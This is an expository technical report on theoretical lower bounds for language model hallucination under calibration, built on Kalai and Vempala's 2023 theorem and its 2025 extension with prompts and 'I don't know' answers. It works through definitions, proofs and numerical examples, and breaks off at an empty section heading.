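# Abstention and deliberate miscalibration as ways around the calibration-based bounds on hallucination

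## The hallucination bound and what calibration means in it

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, such as a wrong birthday, a nonexistent court case, or the title of an article that nobody wrote. Hallucination has several causes, including errors in the training text and models too small to store everything they need to. One cause is purely statistical. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model whose probabilities agree with its training text must fabricate some kinds of facts, at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in that text.

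The theorem depends on that agreement of probabilities, which is a form of calibration, and it counts only false statements. A model can therefore avoid the conclusion by departing from calibration or by abstaining, which means outputting "I don't know" (IDK) instead of an answer. Both have drawbacks. Whether reducing hallucination requires giving up calibration depends on the definition of calibration, and researchers use at least three.

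### Language models and arbitrary facts

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to every possible string of words and generates text by drawing a string at random according to those probabilities. Current models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. A model that predicts the next token is therefore mathematically equivalent to one that generates whole documents.

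Prediction and generation place different demands on that object. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" does its job well, but a program that composes such sentences from nothing will nearly always produce false ones.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to assign high probability to a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, on examples or with rewards for good answers, to turn it into an assistant. The theorem holds for a model at either stage, but base models fit its condition best.

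Kalai and Vempala's theorem also applies only to factoids, their word for plausible pieces of arbitrary information, whether true or false. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because no rule derives it from other facts, so a model has to guess it unless it was in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523, by contrast, is systematic. A model that has learned the rule can get it right without having seen those two numbers together. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, so such errors must have another cause, such as the model representing the problem badly.

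### Calibration, from weather forecasts to texts

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), explains calibration through a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30 percent of the days for which they announced a 30 percent chance of rain, and the same agreement holds for every other probability they announce. The forecaster's calibration curve plots observed frequency against announced probability, and good calibration makes it a diagonal line. Dawid notes that this is a weak requirement. A forecaster who announces the long-run average frequency of rain every day meets it, but such forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow.

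A model that generates text does not output forecasts, so Kalai and Vempala adapted the definition of calibration. They compare two distributions over statements. The model's distribution, g(y), is the probability that it generates a text containing the statement y. The training distribution, p(y), is the frequency of y in an idealised source, from which the actual training set is a finite sample. They compare statements rather than wordings because any fact can be phrased in many ways. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but still generate mostly gibberish.

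The definition of generative calibration groups together all statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in each group, the statements' average probability under the training distribution equals that shared probability. The miscalibration term, written Mis, compares the total probability that the model gives each group with the total that the training distribution gives it. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it lies between 0 and 1. For the theorem itself, Kalai and Vempala also allow broader groups, which they call bins.

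Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 statements with probability 0.0006 and each of 4,000 others with probability 0.0001, so the first group makes up 60 percent of its output and the second 40 percent. If the training distribution also divides 60 to 40 between the two groups, the model is perfectly calibrated. If it divides 50 to 50, each group's share differs from the model's by 0.1, and the miscalibration is 0.1.

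Calibration in this sense does not depend on whether the statements are true. The group of 4,000 might consist of 40 true statements, each with a frequency of 1 percent in the training distribution, and 3,960 falsehoods that never occur there. The average frequency is still 0.0001, so the model is calibrated, yet almost 40 percent of what it generates is false. Even a model that picks uniformly among all possible statements is calibrated, like the forecaster who always announces the average.

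The definition behind the theorem compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur, and it is easily confused with one that compares them with truth. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) uses the latter when it describes a language model as calibrated if, among the statements it rates near some value q, a proportion q are factual. This is also a natural way to read the weather forecaster example.

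Base models tend to be only slightly miscalibrated after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument for why. Pretraining minimises a loss that is low when the model assigns high probability to the training text. If the model puts too much total probability on the statements it rates above some cut-off, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached even a local minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to rescale its probabilities this way, and it covers one cut-off at a time. Calibration at one cut-off is weaker than full calibration, but it is all that their version of the theorem needs.

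### The 2023 bound

For factoids that satisfy certain assumptions, whatever the learning algorithm, Kalai and Vempala show that the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

In symbols, with F for the set of facts, H for the set of falsehoods, MF for the monofact rate and n for the number of training documents:

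g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

The left side is the probability that the model generates a text containing a false factoid. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. The third term on the right is small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the fourth shrinks as the training set grows. The constant 300 is for a 99 percent guarantee, and it increases in inverse proportion to the allowed risk of failure. Miao and Kearns remark that the last two terms are negligible at realistic data sizes, which leaves the monofact rate and miscalibration.

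Suppose there are a million training documents, half of which each report a fact found in no other document, and a million falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 49 percent of its generations. A model with a miscalibration of 0.2 must do so in at least 29 percent, and its actual rate may be much higher.

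The floor on hallucination comes from facts that have probability in the training distribution but do not appear in the training set. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements, as a whole, roughly as much probability as these facts have. Nearly all of that probability goes to false statements, because they far outnumber the true unseen ones and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. If a model gives unseen statements less than this, the shortfall counts as miscalibration, which is why the bound subtracts the miscalibration term.

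Kalai and Vempala show that, in general, a better proof could not raise the lower bound on hallucination by much. They construct an algorithm that memorises the training facts, spreads a probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen factoids, and spreads the rest evenly over the memorised facts. The algorithm is useless as a language model, but with high probability it is very nearly calibrated, and it hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

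### Why facts that appear once measure what is missing

The argument depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution is not in the training set. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but it can be estimated by the monofact rate, the fraction of training entries whose fact appears only once. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a training set has ten diary entries, of which four report fact A, three report fact B, and one each reports facts C, D and E. If one entry is removed at random, its fact is missing from the other nine only if it was C, D or E, which happens three times in ten. Any of the ten entries could have been the last to arrive, so about 30 percent of future entries should report something new. For a training set of n entries, the expected values of the estimate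 and the missing mass differ by at most 1/n, and in any single training set the two are very likely to be within a small multiple of 1/√n of each other. This holds for any distribution and is the source of the last term in the bound.

The bound uses the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear only once divided by the number of training documents. In the diary example, three of the five distinct facts appear only once, which is 60 percent, but the monofact rate is 30 percent because there are ten entries. Short summaries of the theorem, including the one at the head of this section, loosely call this rate the share of facts that appear once.

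The monofact rate depends on the kind of fact. For posts about who ate what, where and when, Kalai and Vempala imagine that half might be unique. References to books and articles should have a low rate, because authors, institutions and indexes all repeat them, so the theorem does not explain the invented citations that have caused trouble for lawyers. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity causes those. They also argue that many facts may appear just once even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates, and because in many natural distributions with a long tail of rare items, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample grows.

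### The assumptions

Kalai and Vempala chose an easy setting, reasoning that if hallucination occurs even there, a messier world is unlikely to remove it. The model generates text without a prompt, and the world it describes does not change. Each document contains at most one factoid. The training data contain no errors, and every fact has some chance of appearing in them. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that under these last two conditions, a fact is anything the training distribution can produce, and everything else counts as a hallucination. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear in Wikipedia would count as false.

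A third assumption is that falsehoods far outnumber facts. For lunches and citations this is plainly right.

The fourth assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, matters most. Under it, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. They also prove a version for less regular worlds, in which the third term grows in proportion to how much more likely the most likely unseen factoid is than the average one. That version tolerates some dependence between facts, such as the rule that a person eats one lunch a day in one place. It becomes worthless if people's meals are highly predictable, and they note that a model might then learn the pattern and hallucinate less.

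Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that regularity, together with the scarcity of facts, caps the probability that a model can be expected to place on true but unseen statements at a value close to zero. The theory therefore leaves almost no room for lucky guesses. Regularity is a reasonable approximation for facts about birthdays and lunches, but they argue that it fails in science, because existing data make some untested chemical formulas far more plausible than others. For such facts, a model that goes beyond its training data produces some discoveries along with its errors, and the bound in its original form does not apply.

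Kalai and Vempala also concede that the minimum rate of hallucination may be lower than their idealised setting implies, because real documents contain many facts that overlap and constrain each other.

### The 2025 version, with prompts and "I don't know"

People mostly use language models by asking them questions, but the 2023 setting has no questions and no way to decline them. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, including both researchers who proved the first theorem, added prompts and abstention. In their model, a prompt arrives at random, such as a request for a certain person's birthday. One answer is correct, the other plausible answers are errors, and "I don't know" (IDK) is always a valid response. The training data may also contain IDK responses. The singleton rate replaces the monofact rate. It is the number of prompts that appear exactly once in the training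 data with an answer other than IDK, divided by the number of training examples.

The bound has the same form. The error rate is at least the singleton rate, minus a miscalibration term, delta, and minus terms that vanish as the number of possible wrong answers and the amount of training data grow. Delta is the difference between the probability that the model places on the responses it rates above a cut-off and the probability that the training distribution places on those same responses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

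The 2025 bound is also much stronger than the 2023 bound for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term of the 2023 bound, at 99 percent confidence, is 300/364, or about 0.82. Subtracting that from any realistic monofact rate leaves a bound of zero or less. The corresponding term of the 2025 bound is 2/364, or about 0.005.

When a model can abstain, "error rate" is ambiguous. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and abstains on the other 600, and 100 of its answers are wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 40 percent. Its selective error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 25 percent. The bounds concern its overall error rate, wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 10 percent.

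The difference between overall and selective error rates matters for interpreting claims about reduced hallucination. If a model that answers every question and is wrong half the time is changed to abstain on four in five questions, chosen at random, its overall error rate falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. Its selective error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong, stays at 50 percent.

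### Three senses of calibration

The bounds use generative calibration, which means that the probabilities with which a model generates statements match how often such statements occur in the training distribution. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this is hard to measure for a real model, because one would have to collect all the wordings of each fact.

Most published measurements are of confidence calibration, which is different from the calibration in the bound. Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. The idea comes directly from weather forecasting. The confidence may be the probability that the model assigns to option B on a multiple-choice test, or a percentage that it writes out. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of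 answers with similar confidence. Even the GPT-4 chart that Kalai and Vempala reprint to illustrate the effect of post-training shows calibration on a multiple-choice test, as they acknowledge in the caption.

The third, newer sense is behavioral calibration. Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target in the prompt, a threshold t such as 75 percent, and that the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstain otherwise. A model that does so at every threshold is behaviorally calibrated, even if it never outputs a number for its confidence. An examiner can check this by comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers as the threshold changes.

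A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. In one hypothetical case, the prompt sets a confidence target of 50 percent and asks for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. In the training distribution, such questions always receive a date, never IDK. Model A outputs one of the 365 dates at random, and Model B always outputs IDK. When asked for the probability that its best guess is right, each model correctly gives 1 in 365.

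| | Model A: a random date | Model B: always IDK |
|---|---|---|
| Generative calibration | satisfied | violated as badly as possible (miscalibration 1) |
| Confidence calibration | satisfied | satisfied |
| Behavioral calibration at this target | violated | satisfied |
| Overall error rate | 99.7 percent | 0 |

Model A passes the generative test because the training distribution also gives each date a probability of 1/365 when averaged over all pairs of person and date. Model B fails because it puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the training distribution. If model A said it was 99 percent sure of each date, it would lose its confidence calibration but keep its generative calibration, because the distribution of its dates would not change.

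The inequality constrains only the first row of the table. Under the theorem, a developer who wants an error rate below the singleton rate has to accept generative miscalibration. Neither proof implies that the model's estimates of its own chances of being right must also be wrong.

### The two openings

Both papers deny that hallucination is unavoidable. In their introduction, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their title that way. Kalai and colleagues use the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" and prove the point with a program that anyone could build. The program looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, passes well-formed sums to a calculator, and outputs IDK to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it is badly calibrated as a model of its training text.

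When the training data fixes the monofact rate and the remaining terms are small, the miscalibration term is one of two parts of the inequality that can still change. A model can shift probability from unseen statements to facts that appear often in training, so that it generates those facts more frequently than the training distribution would. The larger this shift, the lower the minimum hallucination rate that the inequality implies.

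The second way around the bound relies on how it defines an error. IDK is a valid response to a question about an unknown birthday, so it doesn't add to the overall error rate, and a model that abstains wherever it would otherwise have guessed makes no errors under this definition. Mathematically, this partly overlaps with the first way, because a model that outputs IDK more often than its training text does also departs from the training distribution.

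## Theory: how a miscalibrated model can fabricate less

Shifting probability from unseen statements to facts from the training data makes a calibrated model fabricate less, but also makes it miscalibrated. The miscalibration term in the bound measures the size of the shift but not its direction, and a shift the other way makes a model fabricate more.

### The miscalibration term as a distance

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. Kalai and Vempala define miscalibration as the total variation distance between the model's distribution, g, and an averaged version of the training distribution, p. To average p, they group the statements that the model generates with equal probability, and they spread the total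 that p gives each group evenly over its members. If B(y) is the group containing statement y and |B(y)| is the number of statements in it, then:

p̄(y) = p(B(y)) / |B(y)|

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

Because of the averaging, a model can be calibrated and still predict badly. Suppose there are only four statements. The model gives each a probability of 0.25, while the training distribution p gives one of them 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.45. But all four statements belong to one group, and their average probability under p is 0.25, so Mis is zero.

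A real model hardly ever gives two statements exactly the same probability, so grouping statements by exact probability would leave each one in its own group. Averaging would then change nothing, and the model would count as calibrated only if it matched the training distribution exactly. Kalai and Vempala therefore use bins, which are ranges of probability that each hold a roughly equal share of the model's output. The number of bins affects the result. With a single bin, Mis measures only how far the model is from choosing uniformly at random, so even a perfect copy of the training distribution would usually count as miscalibrated. The proof works for any binning that depends only on the model's probabilities.

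### Why calibration leads to fabrication

Let U be the set of statements that do not appear in the training data. Every false statement belongs to U, because the theorem assumes the training data has no errors. The proof first shows that a calibrated model gives U a lot of probability, then that almost none of it falls on true statements.

Total variation limits the gap between two distributions on every set, including U, so:

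g(U) ≥ p̄(U) − Mis(g, p)

The averaged distribution gives U, the set of unseen statements, nearly as much probability as p does, and p(U) is the missing mass. Averaging can take probability away from U only in groups that mix seen and unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala show that the expected loss is at most the number of seen facts multiplied by the highest expected frequency of any single unseen statement. Under their regularity assumption, that frequency is at most 1/|U|, so the expected loss is at most the ratio of seen facts to unseen statements, which is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts. A calibrated model therefore gives unseen statements a total probability of roughly the missing mass or more.

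For the second part, Kalai and Vempala reverse the order of the random draws. In their setting, a world with its facts is drawn first, then a training set from that world. In the proof, they draw the training set first, then a world from those that could have produced it. The joint probabilities are the same, but the training data now determine the model before the draw of the world determines which unseen statements are true. Regularity gives each of these statements the same chance of being true, at most the ratio of facts to unseen statements. So however the model distributes its probability over U, the expected share on true statements is no larger than this ratio. With a million falsehoods for every fact, that share is at most one in a million.

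This also explains the constant 300 in the bound. The two small losses add up to an expected value of at most twice the ratio of facts to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala allow a 1 percent risk of failure and allot two-thirds of it to these losses. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 150 times its mean at most two-thirds of 1 percent of the time, so the losses exceed 300 times the ratio no more often than that. The remaining third of the risk covers the difference between the missing mass and the monofact rate, which produces the term 7/√n.

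### A calibrated model that reaches the minimum

The memorising algorithm that Kalai and Vempala use for their upper bound shows that a calibrated model need not fabricate more often than the monofact rate. The algorithm gives unseen statements a total probability equal to the monofact rate, so its fabrication rate cannot exceed that. It gives every unseen statement one probability and every training fact another, so its miscalibration is at most the difference between the missing mass and the monofact rate. With 99 percent probability, that difference is below about 7.4/√n, or 0.0074 for a million training documents. This result does not require regularity.

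Kalai and colleagues prove a counterpart for models that answer prompts. Their algorithm has a delta of exactly zero. When it has to guess a birthday, it picks uniformly among 365 dates, so it is right once in 365 tries on average. With 99 percent probability, its error rate is at most 364/365 of the singleton rate, plus 13/√N, where N is the number of training examples.

These upper bounds apply to the calibrated models that fabricate least, and other calibrated models can fabricate far more. A model that picks uniformly among all possible statements is perfectly calibrated and fabricates almost every time. It puts seen and unseen statements in one group, and averaging over that group moves probability from facts to falsehoods. Calibration therefore implies a minimum rate of fabrication but no maximum.

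### Four models with the same missing mass

Suppose the missing mass is 0.20, and falsehoods outnumber facts so heavily that practically every unseen statement is false. Four models split their probability differently between training facts and unseen statements. Each keeps the training facts in their true proportions to one another and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the unseen statements. Mis is then the difference between 0.20 and the probability the model gives to unseen statements.

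| Model | Probability on unseen statements | Mis | Minimum fabrication rate under the bound | Actual fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.20 | 0 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Only repeats seen facts | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Reckless | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 40 percent |

Miscalibration permits a lower rate of fabrication but does not cause it. The model that only repeats seen facts and the reckless model are equally miscalibrated, and the bound gives a minimum of zero for both. The first model never fabricates, while the reckless model fabricates twice as often as the calibrated model.

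Das and Srivastava ask whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Their analysis centers on the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. Every falsehood in their analysis lies outside the training data, so a model cannot fabricate more often than it innovates. They also prove that nearly all innovation is fabrication, whether or not the model is calibrated. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, there is a 99 percent probability that at least 99.99 percent of a model's innovation is false.

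They explain informally why no allocation of probability helps. If a model spreads its probability widely over the unseen statements, almost all of it falls on false ones, because few are true. If it concentrates on a few statements, these are almost certainly false, because nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true. In this setting, only a model that never generates unseen statements can avoid fabrication completely.

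Das and Srivastava's result also needs only part of the regularity assumption. It requires that all unseen statements be equally likely to be true, but not that they have the same expected frequency. Without equal expected frequencies, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the number of training documents and eventually makes the bound useless, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's inequality does not include the size of the training set, so in their setting more data helps only if it leads the model to innovate less.

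They tested the relationship on n-gram models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. These models predict each word from the few words before it. For each model, they compared the share of generated texts absent from the training data with the share that did not pass as reviews. They labelled about 900 texts by hand and used four language models as judges. The two rates were close for every judge. The experiment is only weak evidence about factual errors, because the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether its claims were true.

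The bound predicts hallucination poorly because of the gap between the minimum rate and the actual rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating a coefficient for each of its two main terms, but the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. To reduce fabrication, a developer has to choose the direction of the miscalibration, as Miao and Kearns do with selective upweighting, which repeats some training examples.

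### What the move costs in prediction

Pretraining minimises log-loss, the average of −ln(probability) over documents from the training distribution. Its unit is the nat, and lower values mean better prediction. In the example with a missing mass of 0.20, 80 percent of new documents report a fact from the training data and 20 percent report an unseen fact. A model that gives unseen statements a probability u instead of 0.20 predicts the first kind of document slightly better and the second kind worse. Its log-loss rises by:

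0.8 × ln(0.8 / (1 − u)) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / u)

The log-loss figures for this example were calculated for this report and come from neither paper. Reducing u from 0.20 to 0.10 halves the fabrication rate and raises log-loss by about 0.044 nats per document. Reducing it to 0.01 instead raises log-loss by about 0.43 nats. The increase grows without limit as u approaches zero, because a model that gives a new fact zero probability has infinite loss when that fact appears. The reckless model's log-loss is also about 0.092 nats higher than the calibrated model's.

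These increases in loss are small, except for the last step to zero. If a document has 500 tokens and the model's loss is 2 nats per token, the total is 1,000 nats, and an increase of 0.044 nats is less than one part in 20,000 of that.

Kalai and Vempala make a similar point with a contrived model that outputs the single word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise generates text from an ordinary language model. It fabricates less than 1 percent of the time, and its log-loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits (4.6 nats) per document, which is small for a long document. Low log-loss therefore does not by itself require a model to hallucinate, so Kalai and Vempala analyse calibration instead. In the example above, a model reaches a fabrication rate of 1 percent with a much smaller increase in log-loss, 0.43 nats, because it moves probability to facts that do occur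 in new documents.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Training can still correct miscalibration that adds this little to the loss, because training algorithms follow the slope of the loss, which can be substantial even when the total possible reduction is small. Kalai and colleagues base their rescaling argument on this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated.

They choose a cut-off equal to one divided by the number of possible errors. Let A be the set of statements that the model rates above it. Now multiply the probability of every statement in A by a factor s, and divide all probabilities by a common number so that they again add up to 1. This changes the log-loss by:

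ln(1 + (s − 1) × g(A)) − p(A) × ln(s)

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is g(A) − p(A). Its absolute value is delta, the miscalibration term in the 2025 bound. Unless delta is zero, a small change in s lowers the loss.

In the four-model example, A consists of the training facts, and delta equals Mis. The cautious model gives these facts a probability of 0.90, while the training distribution gives them 0.80. The slope is therefore 0.10, so reducing s lowers the loss. At s = 4/9, the model gives 0.80 to training facts and 0.20 to unseen statements. The loss has then fallen by the full 0.044 nats, and the fabrication rate is back to 20 percent. For the reckless model the slope is −0.20, so training moves probability towards the training facts and reduces fabrication.

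Kalai and Vempala mention earlier research showing that simple adjustments after training can both calibrate any predictor and improve its log-loss. They also mention a 2023 paper in which Jarosław Błasiok, Adam Kalai and three others argued that deep neural networks become calibrated naturally as training minimises log-loss, although its results are for a different architecture and a different definition of calibration.

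### Whether training reaches a local optimum

The rescaling argument that base models are calibrated assumes both that the model is flexible and that training comes close to a local minimum of the loss.

Kalai and colleagues define the loss over the whole training distribution, but developers have only a finite sample from it. Because unseen statements don't appear in that sample, the loss on it keeps falling as the probability the model gives them drops to zero. In the example, lowering that probability from 0.20 to zero would reduce the loss on the training documents by about 0.22 nats but would make the loss on new documents infinite. An algorithm that completely minimised the loss on its training documents would produce a model that only repeats them.

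When training passes over the data once, each document is new to the model, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on the training distribution, and the rescaling argument applies. Once training repeats the documents, the two losses begin to diverge, and a lower training loss no longer implies calibration.

An experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues fits this account. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. They measured the monofact rate by counting sets of chemical elements that appeared only once, and varied it from 0 to 100 percent across training sets of the same size. After one pass over the data, the expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly the same at every monofact rate. After three or five passes, it increased with the monofact rate, so repeated passes harmed calibration most when the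 most facts appeared only once in the training data.

This is indirect evidence about the bound. ECE measures confidence calibration, whereas Mis and delta measure generative calibration. A constant error can still be large, and ECE doesn't show whether the model moved probability towards seen facts or away from them. The repeated passes were also made during fine-tuning on 4,000 examples with written-out reasoning, which is very different from pretraining on a large part of the web.

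Real training also stops before it reaches an exact minimum. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the best rescaling saves at least 2 × delta² nats per document. If no rescaling could save more than 0.001 nats, delta would be at most about 0.022. But if training left a possible saving of 0.02 nats, delta could be as large as 0.1, enough to lower the minimum fabrication rate by ten percentage points. A developer would hardly notice 0.02 nats in a total loss of 1,000, so a good overall loss doesn't prove that a model is calibrated.

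Kalai and colleagues describe a more direct check. An auditor can estimate delta by finding the share of texts from the training distribution that the model rates above the cut-off, finding the same share for texts that the model generates, and taking the difference. If the model was trained on the same documents more than once, the auditor should use texts that it has not trained on, because memorisation raises its ratings of texts that it has. The check is easiest for facts with a fixed wording, such as birthdays in a set format.

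The rescaling argument depends on log-loss and does not carry over to post-training with other objectives. If a reward penalises false statements, training can move probability from unseen statements to known facts or to "I don't know", and keep it there.

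## Theory: what saying "I don't know" does to the bound

A model that can pick its own subject can avoid fabrication by only repeating facts from its training data, but a user's question sets the subject for it. If the user asks for a birthday that isn't in the training data, IDK is the only response sure not to be false. The 2025 theorem covers this case, but the 2023 theorem already allowed a model to assert nothing.

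### Documents that state no fact

In the 2023 setting, each document contains at most one factoid. Kalai and Vempala assign the "empty fact" to documents that contain none. The empty fact always counts as true and already seen, so generating such a document is not a hallucination. A document that read only "I don't know" would be one of these.

Calibration limits how often a model can generate the empty fact. If the model gives no other statement the same probability as the empty fact, calibration requires it to generate the empty fact exactly as often as the training distribution does. Suppose 50 percent of documents in that distribution state no factoid, 30 percent state a fact that is in the training set, and 20 percent state a fact that is not. A calibrated model can assert nothing half the time, but it still puts about 20 percent of its probability on unseen statements, nearly all of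 them false. If it moved that 20 percent to the empty fact, it would never fabricate, but its miscalibration would be 0.20.

The monofact rate also accounts for empty documents, because its denominator is the total number of documents. If half the documents state no factoid, the rate cannot exceed 50 percent.

In a footnote, Kalai and Vempala also consider retractions. Their example is a prompt for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which has no true completion. A model could continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea", but they call this unlikely because the training data lacks such retractions.

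Kalai and colleagues later wrote that the 2023 paper does not address expressions of uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, likewise say that it did not consider abstention. They are right that the 2023 setting has no questions for a model to decline, but the bound still covers models that mostly assert nothing, as well as those that always answer. If a model produces text without assertions more often than the training distribution does, the excess enters the miscalibration term.

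### The Arbitrary Facts model

Kalai and colleagues call their setting with questions the Arbitrary Facts model. Prompt c arrives with probability μ(c), and chance picks its correct answer, a_c, uniformly from the possible answers and independently of all other prompts. The training distribution, p, gives the correct answer with probability α_c and IDK otherwise:

p(a_c | c) = α_c

p(IDK | c) = 1 − α_c

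Both responses are valid, and the other possible answers form the set of errors, E_c, which has 364 members for a birthday.

The analysis assumes for simplicity that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, and they expect more errors where it fails. They also concede that correct, wrong and IDK do not cover every response. A model might reply that a birthday is "sometime in autumn", which could be true and useful without fitting any of the three categories.

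The singleton rate, sr, counts only answers, not IDK responses. Suppose a training set has ten examples. Four give Ann's birthday, and one each gives Ben's, Dev's and Eve's. The other three have IDK as the response, two to questions about Ben's birthday and one to a question about Cara's. Ben, Dev and Eve are singletons because each of their birthdays is given exactly once, so the rate is 30 percent. Cara is not a singleton, even though she appears only once, because her birthday is never given.

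The missing mass changes in the same way. It becomes the probability that the next example from the training distribution answers a prompt that the training set never answers. To estimate it, Kalai and colleagues treat all IDK examples as copies of a single item. This adds at most one to the count of items that appear once, so the classical result about such items applies almost unchanged. With 99 percent probability, the singleton rate and the missing mass differ by at most about 11/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a million examples, that is 0.011.

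### How delta handles abstention

With prompts, the cut-off in delta is 1/K, where K is the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. If p̂ is the model's distribution, the set of pairs of prompt and response above the cut-off is:

A = {(c, r) : p̂(r | c) > 1/K}

Delta is again the gap between the model's and the training distribution's probability for this set, now averaged over prompts:

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

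For birthdays the cut-off is 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. A model that guesses evenly among 365 dates gives each date a probability of at most 1/365, just below the cut-off, so none of these guesses belong to A. IDK belongs to A for any prompt on which the model abstains more than 0.27 percent of the time. Replacing even guessing with IDK therefore moves probability from responses outside A to one inside it, and delta reflects the change.

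### The theorem and where IDK enters the proof

For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99 percent, the overall error rate satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues' calibrated algorithm, which memorises known answers and otherwise guesses uniformly, comes close to this minimum. It has δ = 0 and, again with at least 99 percent probability:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

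On each prompt the algorithm abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does.

The third term of the lower bound is about 0.118 for a million training examples and falls to 0.005 only at around a billion. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 percent, the bound guarantees nothing, even for a calibrated model, until the training set has roughly 330,000 examples.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above the cut-off, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of examples from the training distribution, which are all valid, and errors picked at random. They show that the language model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, minus delta and a small term.

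If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/K. The same error has weight at most 1/(2K) in the test mixture. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier's other mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. Suppose the training distribution gives the responses below the cut-off a total probability of 0.20. All of that probability is on valid responses, because the training distribution contains no errors. By the definition of δ, the model gives the same region a probability of at least 0.20 − δ. Each prompt has at most two valid responses, and the model gives each response in this region a probability of at most 1/K, so the valid ones total at most 2/K. The rest, at least 0.20 − δ − 2/K, is the probability that the model gives to errors in this region.

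The last step is to show that the classifier must make mistakes. It can do no better than chance on a prompt that the training data never answer. If it accepts a quarter of the possible dates, it accepts about a quarter of the false ones and has a three-in-four chance of rejecting the true one. These two error rates add up to one whatever share it accepts. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

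Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound with no miscalibration term for questions that have exactly one valid response, such as multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option. A model that must name a date for someone whose birthday it has never seen will be wrong 364 times in 365 on average, whether or not it is calibrated. In the 2023 setting, a miscalibrated model could generate familiar facts instead, but here the prompt fixes the subject. On such prompts, miscalibration reduces errors only if the model can abstain.

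### Birthdays, worked through

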